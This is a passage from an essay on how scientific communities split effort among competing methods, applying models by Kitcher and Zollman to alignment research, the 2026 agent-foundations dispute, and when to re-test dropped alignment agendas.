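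Suppose 20 groups working on the favoured method have a 65% chance of success, and 18 groups would have a 64% chance. If the other two groups would have a 10% chance with a rival method, and the two methods succeed or fail independently, moving them to the rival raises the community's chance from 65% to 67.6%. But if the rival has only a 1% chance, moving them lowers the community's chance to 64.4%. Kitcher's argument therefore supports reviving a dropped agenda only if that agenda is not too unlikely to succeed or the popular agendas are very crowded.

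Kitcher also suggested that ambition could lead researchers to divide themselves sensibly among competing methods. Those who work on a popular method have to share the credit with more people, so a researcher who wants a prize may choose a less popular one, even while believing that the popular one is better. His model assumes that researchers know each method's chances of success and how many others are working on it. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg (2011) criticised those assumptions and found that simulated scientists who knew about only some of their colleagues' choices often divided the work badly.

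In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman studied how a community can give up on the better method too early. One of his examples was the ulcer bacterium. In 1954 the physician Eddy Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and reported no sign of bacteria living there, which discouraged others from looking.

In Zollman's simulations, each scientist repeatedly uses whichever of two methods currently looks better, then sees how well it worked and what results their connected colleagues got. A run of bad luck can make the better method look worse, and if everyone hears about it at once, they may all switch. Then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but settled on the better method more often. Stubbornness helped in a similar way, but when combined with poor communication,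 it made a community keep using the worse method for too long.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) found that fewer connections between scientists help only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, little data, and methods of nearly equal quality. Much of alignment research may fit that description. A more serious mismatch with Zollman's model is that its scientists steadily get unbiased results from whichever method they use, while many alignment ideas have never had a test that could produce such results.

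### The dispute over agent foundations

In 2026 alignment researchers argued about whether the field had given too little support to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. One of the better-known results in agent foundations is about a game in which selfish players would normally betray each other. If two programs playing the game can read each other's code, then under the right conditions each can prove that the other will cooperate, and so both cooperate.

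The dispute began with a series of posts by Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and now works on agent foundations. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo concedes to his opponents that AI could approach human-level intelligence without any fundamentally new ideas about what intelligence is, as some researchers had predicted. But he argues that people may still need a deeper theory to make such systems safe.

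One commenter replied that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any such theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, life before Darwin, and computation before Turing. He argued that the greatest theories are so simple that almost nobody can imagine them beforehand, and that it is hard to tell a messy subject from one people do not yet understand. He acknowledged that not every field has produced such a theory.

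Newton, Darwin and Turing succeeded, so this list has the same bias as a list of vindicated outsiders. A fair list would also include people who expected a simple theory of the mind and did not find one. Researchers in cybernetics looked for principles common to animals and machines, but the field faded as a unified science. Early AI researchers hoped to build a general-purpose reasoning engine, then decided that intelligence needed vast amounts of specific knowledge. IBM's speech recognition group, directed by Fred Jelinek, did better with statistics than with theories of language.

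Bayes' rule supports only part of Ngo's argument. Suppose that 95% of subjects with an undiscovered simple theory look hopelessly messy beforehand, and so do 99% of subjects without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.96, so looking messy is hardly any evidence either way. Ngo is right that his critic cannot dismiss agent foundations just because intelligence looks complicated. But his examples do not make a simple theory of intelligence more likely.

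Other commenters thought that little had come of the work. One early contributor described agent foundations as an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI systems that companies are now building. This is a stronger objection because it concerns results, but how much weight it deserves depends on how many people have tried. Another participant pointed out that only a few academics and MIRI had come close to looking for a physics-like theory of intelligence. A researcher whom MIRI once funded blamed the institute for neglecting useful earlier work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. This researcher thought that many people wrongly concluded the whole approach was hopeless when MIRI gave up.

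The dispute also casts doubt on Kitcher's hope that ambition would draw people to neglected ideas. A commenter on Ngo's post described a group that avoided work likely to make AI more capable, studied the theory of agents instead, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. People who work on neglected ideas face less competition for credit, but that does not help much if funders give the work little credit.

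### Less time, but cheaper tests

Geologists could wait half a century for continental drift to be accepted, but alignment researchers may not have that long. If dangerous AI is a few years away, an idea that is proved right in 2060 will come too late to help. The forum post *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* includes a guess that alignment work is 10% to 20% done and will not be finished in time at the current pace.

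Slow revivals can make a re-test less valuable. In the earlier example, 30 of the 1,000 rejected ideas eventually revived, but only 5 did so within five years. If the same fraction, one in six, applied to an agenda with a 1% chance of eventual success, its chance of succeeding within five years would be about 1 in 600, which is too low to justify the test in the example above.

Past delays may exaggerate the problem, since many ideas waited decades only because nobody looked at them again. Some also lacked a tool that now exists. For example, monitoring an AI system's written reasoning became practical soon after companies began releasing models that reason at length. Short timelines therefore favour ideas for which the tool they lacked has just become available over ideas that need another generation of theoretical work.

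AI systems can now write code and run experiments, which makes some re-tests cheaper. If they halved the cost of the re-test, from 0.1 units to 0.05, it would be worth running for any idea with a chance above 1 in 980, compared with 1 in 490 before.

The saving is limited because people still have to choose the idea, design a fair measure of success and check the result. Ordinary projects get cheaper too, so dropped ideas will still compete with them for money and attention.

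Cheap tests also produce more false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 dropped ideas were right, a test that passes 80% of right ideas and 10% of wrong ones would pass about 8 right ideas and 99 wrong ones. An idea that passes should therefore get a second, independent test before anyone funds a programme.

### What to ask about a dropped agenda

Before paying for a re-test, a funder can ask why researchers dropped the idea, whether that reason still holds, and what cheap test would tell. In 1983 the main obstacle to neural networks was that researchers had no good way to train several layers. Backpropagation removed it, and reading handwritten digits was a cheap test with a clear result. The same questions give different answers for three alignment ideas:

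| Idea | Why work stopped or stayed small | Does the reason still hold? | A possible cheap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market making | Hardly anyone developed the original proposal | Yes, but neglect is not evidence of a fault | Train small models on questions with known answers and see whether the predictions become more accurate |
| Quantilizers | Few people took them up, and the guarantee weakens over many steps | The mathematical limit does; the neglect could end | Plant a rare harmful answer in a task and compare a quantilizer with the usual penalty for drift |
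| MIRI's earlier research | Its leaders lost hope of finishing in time | It depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives | See whether a theorem about ideal agents predicts something about trained networks that simpler accounts miss |

The last test is the hardest to design. Researchers would have to choose the prediction before looking at the network, and one failed prediction might count only against the theorem behind it. If supporters cannot name any affordable test whose result would change their minds or a funder's, the agenda has to compete as a full programme. In the example above, a 1% chance was too low for that.
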